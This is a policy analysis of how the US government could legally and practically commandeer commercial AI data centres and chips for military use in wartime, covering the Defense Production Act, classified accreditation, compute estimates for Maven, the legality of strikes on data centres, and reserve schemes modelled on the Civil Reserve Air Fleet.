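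The June action compelled nobody, although headlines about "invoking" the Act suggested something stronger. In a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 11 June, Trump found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. A finding in those words allows officials to bring manufacturers together to plan production through voluntary agreements under section 708. The war with Iran had depleted American stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). Cloud companies could in principle make a similar agreement to share computing.

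In September Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use the Act's energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). In December Interior issued an interim rule on rated orders and allocation orders for energy, modelled on the Energy Department's existing rule, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). These powers could affect computing indirectly, because in a severe power shortage whoever allocates energy may decide which data centres run.

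In October Trump used Title III again, this time to expand petroleum capacity, in a memorandum that named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The Pentagon had asked Congress for about $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act money for the 2027 financial year, compared with the total of at least $13.1 billion that Congress had provided since 2020. The request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. It is about 40 times the $750 million limit on carried-over money.

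### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act has an expiry date, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. The expiring parts lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived them until 30 January 2026, and in December 2025 extended them to 30 September 2026.

Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The President signed the law on 2 September, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026).

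As of 5 December, it was still undecided whether the Act would be renewed beyond 11 December. Government funding runs out on the same day, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that members of Congress were discussing another stopgap to February or March. A new stopgap would renew the Act only if it included a clause to do so, as the September law did separately from its funding provisions.

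Four provisions of the Act never lapse. Section 104 bars the President from using the Act to control wages or prices without approval from Congress. Section 707 shields companies that comply with orders, section 708 allows voluntary agreements, and section 721 covers government review of foreign investment. During a lapse, officials could therefore still organise willing cloud companies, but could not use the Act to issue new rated orders to unwilling ones.

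A longer renewal is pending in the House. H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the expiring parts to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April, but as of 13 August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The bill would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency for some uses of Title I. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a possible restriction on the priority powers in general. In the bill's text, however, the condition appears in the clause about controlling the general distribution of a material, so it might not apply to ordinary rated orders for computing. The bill would also limit this control of distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

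Some of the bill's smaller changes could matter more to an AI company. The President can currently act as "necessary or appropriate". The bill would leave only "necessary", which would weaken the government's best argument for removing a usage policy. Lawsuits would have to start in the federal appeals court in Washington, so a company could no longer ask its local trial court for an emergency order. Fines would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a large developer.

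Other parts of the bill would help the government. Agencies could waive "relevant regulations" to speed up priority purchases of critical technologies, and an aggressive official might read that as permission to set aside the grounds for refusal. A reserve of private experts, trained in advance for temporary government posts, could reduce the hiring delays that slow any conversion. A new subcommittee would study how technologies such as AI and semiconductors could serve national defence. The bill's changes to Title I leave open whether a usage policy is part of the product.

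### Other emergency powers

If the Act lapsed, the Pentagon could still use older laws that grant some of the same powers. The Act lapsed once before from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order that relied on those older laws to keep giving military orders priority.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act lets the President place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A second law applies in wartime or when war is imminent, and covers products that a manufacturer usually makes or is capable of making. Both let the government take possession of a plant whose owner refuses, which goes further than today's Defense Production Act. But they concern articles, materials and the plants that make them, and time on a cloud company's chips is a service,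 so a court might well decide that these laws do not cover it.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the government to close facilities for wire communication, or to use and control them in return for just compensation, if the President proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States. The cables and switches that link a data centre to its users fit that description fairly well, but the chips that train and run models fit it badly because they mainly calculate rather than transmit. The section is therefore probably better suited to disconnecting a data centre than to commandeering its computing power.

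Britain has a broader power that expires much sooner. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when war threatens serious damage to the country's security, if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations can allow officials to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, so the government could take over a data centre outright. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can then make new ones.

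## Moving military work onto commercial data centres

If the Air Force's satellite images are secret, it needs more than a rated order for 2,000 chips. The chips sit among other customers' machines, on a network connected to the public internet, and the technicians who maintain them may not have security clearances. All of this has to change before the data centre receives any secret images.

### From commercial hall to secret network

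If a cloud company handed over one hall of a working data centre, engineers would start by disconnecting it from the company's public network, because American classified networks never connect to the public internet. They would also disconnect it from the internal network that staff use to restart failed servers and install software remotely. Dedicated links with encryption devices at each end would then connect the hall to a government network. After that, somebody would have to check every software update before carrying it into the hall.

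Government restrictions on software slow users down considerably. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official who gets as much done in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home as in four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work, so people on secret networks may be even further behind.

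The hall also needs staff with security clearances. No federal rule requires clearances or background checks for staff at AI data centres, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), although commercial clouds that host federal systems must meet the physical security rules of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for such clouds. Classified data centres employ only US citizens. A company could bring in cleared technicians from its government sites, but those sites would be busy in the same crisis. Electricians and cooling engineers also need clearances or escorts, since any of them could plug in a device.

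A data hall that handles the most sensitive intelligence has to become a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a sealed room with controlled entry. Builders must account for every duct and cable that passes through its walls. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the leading labs, announced that it would run its cloud inside SCIFs. Leidos, a defence contractor, would handle accreditation and secure design, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). The companies plan to take CoreWeave's platform into approved rooms, which is a much smaller job than converting its existing sites.

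Accreditation begins once the hall is ready for inspection. Assessors test its defences, and an official formally accepts any remaining risk. NATO's adoption of the Maven Smart System, a planning and targeting tool that the American military already used, gives some idea of how long this can take. AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that a team of eight took a little over a year to bring NATO's version to full operation and full accreditation on classified networks. AFCEA, a military communications association, presents this as record speed.

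Changes inside an approved system go faster. The Pentagon decided early in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. A senior official told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September. Maven had switched months earlier. The Pentagon could do this in roughly half a year because it replaced the models but kept its already accredited networks.

Commercial AI sites have an advantage over older classified sites in power and cooling. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, the chip that the newest models call for, comes in racks that need liquid cooling and draw around 120 kilowatts each, several times what most older server rooms can supply. Modern commercial halls already have the pipes and the grid connection, while older classified halls may have neither, and adding them is slow. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* estimates that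 a 100-megawatt AI data centre needs about 2,700 tons of copper, and that delivery times for large transformers have grown from under a year to more than two years, or more than four by one of its figures. American Security Project estimates that, as of May 2026, about 60% of the data centre capacity that American companies planned for 2027 was at a standstill. For a government in a hurry, securing a commercial site that has power is therefore probably quicker than bringing power to a site that is already secure.

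When the emergency ends, operators have to remove all military data before the company takes back its data hall. The working memory attached to an AI chip loses its contents once the power is off, but drives keep theirs, and flash drives store some data in spare areas that an ordinary delete command never reaches. Operators can encrypt everything from the first day and destroy the key at the end, or they can shred the drives, which is more reliable but costs more. They also have to check the firmware, the low-level software built into each machine, at the start as well as the end, because an earlier customer could have tampered with it. If engineers have fine-tuned a model on secret data, its weights are secret too and also have to be removed.

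### Walls or software

Most of this work follows from a decision to protect secrets by keeping everyone else physically away from them. The alternative is to run secret workloads alongside those of other customers and rely on software and encryption to protect them. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major, argues for doing this temporarily in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (QOSHE, 2026), under emergency conditions that the government would define in advance. She notes that Google's cloud already hosts sensitive government information behind software controls, though that information is unclassified.

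Ordinary encryption protects data on a drive or in a cable. A processor normally has to decrypt the data before it can do anything with them, and at that moment whoever controls the machine can read them. Encrypted processing, which the industry calls confidential computing, narrows this gap in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor.
2. When the machine starts, the processor measures the software it has loaded and signs a report of the result.
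3. A server that the military controls checks the report. If the software matches an approved version, the server releases the key to the data.
4. The processor decrypts the data inside a protected area that the cloud company's own software cannot read, and encrypts the results before they leave.

Homomorphic encryption is a stronger method that computes on data without decrypting them, but it is still far too slow for large language models.

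Confidential computing shifts trust from the cloud company to the chip's designer. A flaw in the design would expose every site that uses the chip at once. A technician who can open the server might attach probes to its circuits. The cloud company can also see how much work arrives and when, and a sudden rise at three in the morning could reveal an operation. Encryption also cannot stop anyone from shutting the servers down.

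Physical separation deals with most of these dangers, but not all. A cleared employee can still steal secrets. Hardware can arrive with something hidden in it, and American Security Project points out that American companies regularly buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment for data centres from China. Separation also concentrates secret work in a few buildings that an enemy can find.

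Carroll accepts that software controls are not foolproof but thinks that in a fast crisis they could let the military retrain a vital model in days instead of weeks. That makes the risk reasonable for short-lived secrets, such as where a convoy will be tonight, but not for the names of informants, whose exposure would remain dangerous for decades. The controls save time only if officials approve them beforehand. Current rules require classified work to run in dedicated, government-controlled environments, so a government that waited for a war to start would have to rewrite them before it could use commercial chips this way.

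### The spy agencies' chip shortage

In 2026, American intelligence agencies needed more computing capacity than approved buildings could provide. In May the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy them advanced chips, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress still had to agree. Meanwhile, the administration was redirecting $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner.

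The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on secret material because the classified clouds had too few of the Grace Blackwell chips those versions needed. The agencies run most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud, and they had not previously set aside enough money for buildings that could house such chips. Even if the $9 billion had arrived at once, Amazon and the other providers would have needed a long time to build, because companies cannot quickly upgrade commercial data centres for classified work.

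The agencies had two ways around the shortage, neither very satisfactory. They could work on some problems on unclassified networks, which risked exposing secrets, or they could use a model that runs on older chips, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The White House let the NSA keep using Mythos under a contract that the two sides were then completing.

A general shortage of chips was part of the trouble. Anthropic itself was having outages and rationing its service at busy times. But the agencies' $9 billion was small compared with what companies were spending. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that private investment in AI infrastructure had exceeded $400 billion in 2025. Amazon alone committed $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The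 agencies' sum was about 4% of Amazon's. A buyer with $9 billion and an ordinary building could have got chips, if not immediately, but the agencies needed buildings that had both the power to run the chips and permission to hold secrets, and very few such buildings existed.

### How many chips the Iran war took

Palantir, a data company, built the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon. The system combines drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports into one picture and helps staff pick targets and plan strikes. With its help, American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war. Palantir's contract ceiling for the system had passed $1 billion by May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

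Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) cites a Pentagon spokesperson for the 4,425% rise in Maven's daily tokens, to about 20 billion. The spokesperson also said that unclassified use rose 38% and classified use 89% from one month to the next. These two percentages probably count something like users or sessions, in which case each user was feeding the system far more text than before. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the number of users had quadrupled and that "daily AI data consumption", a term he did not define, had grown eightfold.

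Maven had more than 50,000 users, so 20 billion tokens comes to about 400,000 each. A civilian who uses AI heavily to write code might use 250,000 in a day. Software was probably feeding large collections of reports into the models automatically, since soldiers were unlikely to be typing that much.

How many chips does such a day need? The answer depends on the model's active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each token. (Many large models use only some of their weights at a time.) Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The Pentagon does not publish the sizes of its models, so assume 100 billion active parameters:

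- One token takes 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10¹¹ operations.
- 20 billion tokens take 2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²¹ operations.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average load is about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.
- A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second that achieves 10% of its rating delivers 10¹⁴.
- Dividing the load by that gives about 460 chips.

The 10% allows for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory, which is considerable when a model writes its answer one token at a time. Breaking Defense mistakenly describes tokens as individual mathematical operations. If they were, one chip could have processed the whole day's tokens in a fraction of a second.

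The result moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 20 billion active parameters, chips achieving 40% of their rating | about 23 |
| Base case | about 460 |
| Base case, with the whole day's work squeezed into eight hours | about 1,400 |
| 1 trillion active parameters | about 4,600 |
| 1 trillion active parameters, eight hours, chips achieving 5% | about 28,000 |

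All of these estimates leave out some computing needs. Long documents take extra operations, each network needs its own copies of the models and some spares, and the token counts may not cover the software that scans drone video. Doubling or tripling the base case to allow for these needs would be reasonable.

Military use on ordinary days requires far less computing power. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Stanley told a court in June that Maven's users processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. On the base assumptions, that would take about 46 chips. Stanley was supporting the government's effort to dismiss a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI, the company behind the Grok models, so he had a strong incentive to make military demand sound large.

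Commercial clusters are much bigger. xAI's training clusters around Memphis have hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. The base estimate for Maven's busiest day would take up less than 0.25% of a 200,000-GPU cluster, and the most pessimistic estimate in the table would take up about 14%. Even a war that produced a hundred times as many tokens would need 46,000 chips on the base assumptions, or just under a quarter of that cluster.

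Stanley described the Pentagon's plans for three tiers of computing sites: national centres of at least 100 megawatts, regional centres of at least 10, and portable units of up to one megawatt that could travel by truck or ship. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a one-megawatt unit can run 500 chips, which might have been enough for Maven's busiest day.

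The overall supply of chips therefore did not limit Maven. It is harder to tell whether the supply of approved chips did. There was enough approved capacity for the system to process its 20 billion tokens at that peak, but nobody outside knows what users went without. Stanley told a conference that his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but "can we keep up?", and that the Pentagon was trying to add capacity at every level of classification. The choice of models was narrow. Grok was one of only four supporting critical operations on the Secret and Top Secret networks, according to The Decoder's account of the court filing. Together with the spy agencies' trouble, this suggests that approved capacity for the latest models was scarce even though the country as a whole had plenty of computing power. Constantin likewise concludes that clearance, rather than the supply of chips, limits the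 market for classified cloud services.

Training a large model would take far more computation than running one. It requires about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model, and a large model learns from trillions of tokens. Training one with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, as much as 1,500 of Maven's peak days. At 40% of their rated speed, 460 chips would need about a year and 10,000 would need 17 days. Demand on this scale explains much of the interest in reserve computing, including the Special Competitive Studies Project's proposal for contracts that would open commercial data centres to classified work in wartime.

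### Israel after October 2023

Israel's military increased its use of commercial AI even more steeply, over a longer period. In February 2025 the Associated Press, citing internal company information, reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI services in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. Its use of Microsoft's servers for general computing rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

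As with Maven, the largest figure looks impressive because it measures growth from a small starting point. The doubling of stored data is a better guide to the physical load on Microsoft's data centres, and a company of that size could easily absorb it.

Israel got its extra capacity largely by using commercial cloud services as they were. Its signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI language model on Microsoft's cloud, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. It also used Amazon's cloud, whose AI tools were better than the government's own. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, also runs on the public cloud, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

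Renting ordinary commercial capacity avoids the need for walled-off facilities and most of the waiting, but it leaves the company in control. In autumn 2025, Microsoft cut off Israel's Unit 8200 from some of its cloud services. The US government would find that degree of company control hard to accept for its own secrets, and its rules are stricter in any case. But for a state with few data centres of its own, renting may be the only way to expand its military computing within weeks.

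### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran has already treated commercial data centres as part of a war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The attacks cut power and started fires, and the water used to put the fires out did further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps.

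At the end of April Amazon expected recovery to take several more months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In mid-September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, which are groups of data centres meant to fail independently of each other. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, Haranas reported. Most customers had moved by then, using backups or copies they could still reach. Amazon gave no date for a full recovery, and the Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

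Cheap drones thus put expensive buildings out of action for at least half a year. A military that moves onto commercial sites can preserve its weights and data by keeping copies elsewhere, but it would have to replace any destroyed chips, and its order would compete with every other. Data centres are also vulnerable to cyberattacks. In 2024, according to American Security Project, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service said they had all but destroyed a data centre that Russia's military and energy companies used.

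It is not publicly known whether any military was using the Gulf sites. The Intercept (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, and that Iran has described sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". Amazon works for the Pentagon and hosts Maven. But the Pentagon's rules require cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorises an exception, so it would be surprising to find secret American data in a commercial building in Dubai. Running AI models there is somewhat more plausible, because running them farther away would add delay.

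### When a shared data centre is a lawful target

The law of war divides all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. For a data centre, the relevant criteria are use, meaning what it does now, and purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it.

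A data centre that runs targeting software or stores current intelligence clearly qualifies as a military objective, but one that holds only the personnel files of park rangers does not. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes explains that having trained a military model last year is not enough either, because destroying the building now would not take the model away from the soldiers using it. A contract between the owner and a military is also not enough by itself, since the building must be serving the military or be about to.

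Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* says that, under the rule on purpose, an attacker needs reliable evidence that the enemy will use an object militarily, and that "mere capacity for conversion to military use" is not enough. Almost any large data centre could do military work, so without this limit an enemy could lawfully bomb nearly all of them. The status of a site that has agreed to do military work in wartime is less clear. The agreement alone probably leaves it civilian in peacetime, but once a war has started and its customers are moving out, an attacker could reasonably conclude that military work will follow. A site can also become civilian again when the military work stops and nobody plans to resume it, though the enemy may not know that this has happened.

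The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat an object as civilian if it doubts whether the object is a military target. Iranian state media said that the Guards had struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to know a site's role before striking it. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the sites or was almost certain to use them. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) goes further and calls them likely war crimes. Just Security's more cautious conclusion fits the public evidence better, because only Amazon and its customers know whether a military was using the sites.

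If one hall of a ten-hall data centre does military work, most lawyers would say that the whole building is a military objective. They disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers in the other nine halls counts as civilian damage. The United States and Israel take the view that it does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh this damage against the military gain, and must use a more precise method if feasible, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone. On both views, the attacker must count harm to people in and near the building, and injuries or deaths that follow from the loss of its services.

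Buildings are assessed separately as targets, even when they share a site. A company that takes on secret work can therefore protect its other customers, at least in theory, by giving that work its own building, but this also shows the enemy exactly where to aim. Spreading the work over many sites makes each strike less useful to the enemy, so an attacker has less military gain to weigh against harm to nearby civilians, but it also turns more buildings into possible targets.

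Data centre staff are civilians, and an attacker may not target them unless they take a direct part in hostilities. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that some of them could do so. Adjusting a targeting model during a strike might count as direct participation, while replacing a failed fan probably would not.

Data centre owners should not expect an attacker to pay for the damage it causes. Tech Policy Press cites an arbitration over a telegraph company in Cuba whose contract obliged it to carry Spanish government messages. The tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company nothing for its wartime losses, and claims over the 2026 strikes would very probably fail for the same reason. A cloud company asked to host classified work would do well to get a contract in which its own government agrees to cover the loss of the building.

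## Reserve computing arranged before a crisis

A government and a cloud company can agree in peacetime on which machines the company would hand over, how soon, and who would pay for a bombed building. American airlines have had this kind of agreement with the Pentagon, called the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, since 1952. Most proposals for reserve computing copy it.

### What the airlines promise

Each airline signs a contract pledging aircraft for emergencies. To join the international part of the fleet, it must commit at least 40% of its suitable aircraft and keep four cockpit crews for each one, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. In return, the Pentagon gives members access to its peacetime passenger and cargo business. It also guarantees at least 12 hours of use a day for every aircraft it calls up, according to Air Mobility Command, the Air Force's transport arm.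 Without that guarantee, an airline could earn nothing from a called-up aircraft that sat idle.

Military inspectors visit an airline before it gets a contract, and officials then review its safety, finances and performance every six months. In a crisis, the military decides where the aircraft go, while the airline's own crews keep flying and maintaining them.

Stage I of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet is for regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilisation. The head of US Transportation Command can activate any stage with the Defense Secretary's approval. Airlines then have 24, 48 or 72 hours to get their aircraft ready, depending on the stage. The military also asks for volunteers, and can order an activation if too few airlines come forward, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

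There have been three major call-ups, the first of which grew from Stage I to Stage II:

| Date and crisis | Stage | Aircraft called up |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait | I | 17 passenger, 21 cargo |
| January 1991, start of the Gulf War | II | up to 77 passenger and 39 cargo in total |
| February 2003, build-up to the Iraq war | I | 47 passenger |
| August 2021, evacuation from Afghanistan | I | 18 |

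The 1990 and 1991 figures come from *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Chenoweth, 1993), and the 2021 figure comes from *Everything you need to know about the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (We Are The Mighty). In 2003 the military could also have taken 31 cargo aircraft under Stage I but left them with their owners (*DOD activates commercial airlift reserves*, Gilmore, 2003). Stage III would have brought in 927 aircraft that year (*Defense taps commercial aircraft for Middle East deployments*, Government Executive, 2003).

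The Gulf War was by far the largest test. Airlines flew 5,460 missions and carried 726,000 passengers and 230,000 tons of cargo for $1.4 billion, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*. They moved more than 60% of the troops who travelled by air and about a quarter of the air cargo.

Chenoweth concluded that the fleet works, but found that the first call-up had exposed many gaps. The government's liability insurance did not clearly cover all military missions. Some airlines had never carried hazardous cargo. Ground crews built pallets to the wrong dimensions because the military's tracking system lacked current information about commercial flights. Airline pilots had no secure way to talk to commanders in the war zone. The programme was 38 years old by then, so an untested contract probably contains similar gaps.

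The US military has since begun to adapt the model to commercial space companies (Davenport, *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve*). For computers, the closest thing to a real trial came during the pandemic.

### The COVID-19 consortium and its successor

In March 2020 the US government, technology companies and universities set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers free use of supercomputers. Within a week they had a working system for sharing out computer time, largely because they borrowed the National Science Foundation's existing process for reviewing proposals. By October 2021 the consortium had 43 members in several countries and more than 600 petaflops of computing power, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021).

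A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Supercomputer ratings normally refer to more precise arithmetic than AI models need, and an H100 chip can do roughly 60 trillion operations a second at that precision. The consortium therefore had about as much computing power as 10,000 H100s, and the largest AI clusters of 2026 have many times more.

Reviewers approved more than 100 projects from over 180 proposals. Researchers studied the virus's structure and spread, looked for possible drugs, simulated airflow and modelled demand for hospital beds. The Council, a White House body, based its case for a permanent successor to the consortium more on the number of projects than on treatments or lives saved. It also acknowledged that earlier work with the health agencies could have done more for patients. The consortium is therefore good evidence that owners can share computers quickly, but weaker evidence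 of the benefits.

It also moved fast under conditions that a military reserve would not have. Members volunteered, signed no formal partnership agreements and supported only openly publishable research. The machines did much the same kind of work as before, but for different scientists. Even so, the effort delayed other research and put a heavy load on staff.

The Council's blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve would replace these improvised arrangements with standing ones. A programme office would sign up computer owners in advance, write the rules for starting and ending an emergency, and run at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve each activation. The Council thought the consortium's research-only model was inadequate for many important uses, including defence, and wanted the reserve to handle sensitive work.

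The blueprint's best idea is for the government to fund about 20% more capacity than an agency needs, in exchange for a much larger share of the agency's machines in an emergency. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory plans to buy 1,000 chips and the government pays for another 200. In ordinary years the laboratory's scientists use all 1,200, so none sit idle. In an emergency they hand over 600 and keep the other 600. The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year, so nearly all the money would go to machines.

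Interest from industry was modest. When the White House asked for ideas in December 2020, it received seven replies, none from a large cloud company in its own name.

*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a trial of the plan on 21 August 2024. Twenty experts discussed two hypothetical disasters, a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. They thought they could solve the technical problems of working together fairly quickly, but they worried more about legal authority. Even during a crisis, an agency can need months to get permission to share its computers with another agency, and may need action from Congress or the President.

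Agencies that must publish their data also said they would struggle to work with partners that must keep theirs private. Disputes over who bears the risk of intellectual property claims had already restricted one agency's partnerships with companies. The group could not agree on how serious an emergency should be to justify activating the reserve. The Pentagon sent people, but no company took part and neither scenario involved a war, so the exercise provides little evidence about secret work on commercial chips. The obstacles arose between branches of the same government, and a reserve that included private owners would probably face more.

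The Pentagon and the Army belong to the reserve's pilot office, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The office's latest listed activity is a workshop in March 2025, and there is little sign that it has any machines on standby.

### Four proposals for the military

Proposals for a military reserve differ mainly in how much of the conversion they would complete before a war. The earlier example of a hypothetical nine-month conversion can show roughly how much time each proposal would save.

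The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, told the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies and other owners of computing infrastructure that would give it priority access in a national emergency. Unlike compulsory orders, such an agreement would survive a lapse of the Defense Production Act. But an agreement that covers only the contract would shorten the example from nine months to eight.

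It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has signed any such agreement, and one could exist in secret. But in April and August 2026, outside experts were still urging the government to negotiate this kind of access, which suggests that no general arrangement was in place by then.

The August proposal came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Under its Strategic Compute Reserve, companies would also secure and certify their sites in peacetime so that the sites could switch to classified work in a war. In the example, completing the contract, access and accreditation beforehand cuts the total to four months, three for adaptation and one for integration. If engineers had also adapted a model beforehand, only the month of integration would remain.

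That makes the proposal far more valuable than a promise of access alone, but also harder to carry out. A hall full of ordinary customers' data can't meet the rules for Secret work. A company could build the walls, hire cleared technicians and lay the encrypted links in advance, but inspectors would still have to check the machines after the customers left. A realistic version would therefore shorten accreditation a great deal but not eliminate it. Someone would also have to pay for cleared staff during years when the hall did no Secret work.

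In an essay in The Hill, which QOSHE reposted in April 2026, Katherine Carroll proposes using software controls instead of walls, which would avoid most of that building work. She is a serving officer, so she speaks for the likely users of such a reserve and has no obvious commercial stake. She argues against filling classified data centres with spare chips, because the chips would sit idle between crises and buying them would raise prices for everyone else.

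If a chip rents for $3 an hour, keeping 10,000 of them idle for a year costs about $263 million in lost rent. Calling up the same chips for 17 days, the time the earlier estimate allowed for training one large model, costs about $12 million. A government would have to expect more than 20 such emergencies a year before the idle stockpile became cheaper, though it might still pay extra to have some chips ready at once.

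OpenAI asked for something closer to a stockpile. In the company's letter to Congress, Lehane called for computing that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control" and compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the country's emergency oil supply. OpenAI would gain from having more places to run its models.

A reserve of dedicated chips is only weakly comparable to an oil reserve, because oil keeps for decades in a salt cavern while chips become outdated within a few years. But dedicated chips need not sit idle, since intelligence agencies that cannot run the newest models would use them immediately. This would relieve an existing shortage but leave little spare capacity for a war, unless officials had decided in advance which everyday government work to stop. Dedicated chips seem best suited to the first days of a crisis, when no commercial site is ready,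 while commercial chips called up by the government seem best suited to large jobs that come later.

### Who would lose their chips, and who would pay

AI chips already run close to full load, so a reserve modeled on the air fleet would take them from paying users every time it was called up. Airliners are busy too, and airlines had to change their schedules when the Pentagon took 18 planes in August 2021. The main difference is that a displaced passenger can usually find a seat on another flight, while a company that loses its chips may find no others. According to CNAS, AI developers have consistently said that they want more computing power than supply chains can deliver.

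A reserve with a fairly small share of the chips could still cover a lot of military work. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet has about 450 of more than 7,000 American airliners, or just under 7%, according to a Mitchell Institute paper covered in Defense Daily's *Increase In CRAF Planes Would Bolster USAF Airlift For Pacific, Paper Says*. The same share of a 200,000-chip cluster is about 14,000 chips. That is about 30 times the base estimate for the Maven targeting system's busiest day in the Iran war, and enough to train the large model in the earlier example in about 12 days.

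The burden would fall unevenly, however. If only a few sites were fit for classified work, their customers would lose all their computing while other companies' customers would be unaffected. The reserve would spread the loss more fairly if a cloud company could move customers between sites, but moving them takes time and some spare capacity.

Within a site, contracts would largely determine which customers lost access first. Cloud companies already sell some capacity at a discount on condition that they can take it back at short notice. Start-ups and academic researchers are among the buyers, and they would probably be the first to lose access. Companies training a model would come next. Their engineers regularly save the model's state and can resume from the last save, so a pause would delay them by weeks but destroy little work. Services in live use, such as a hospital's or a bank's, should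 come last.

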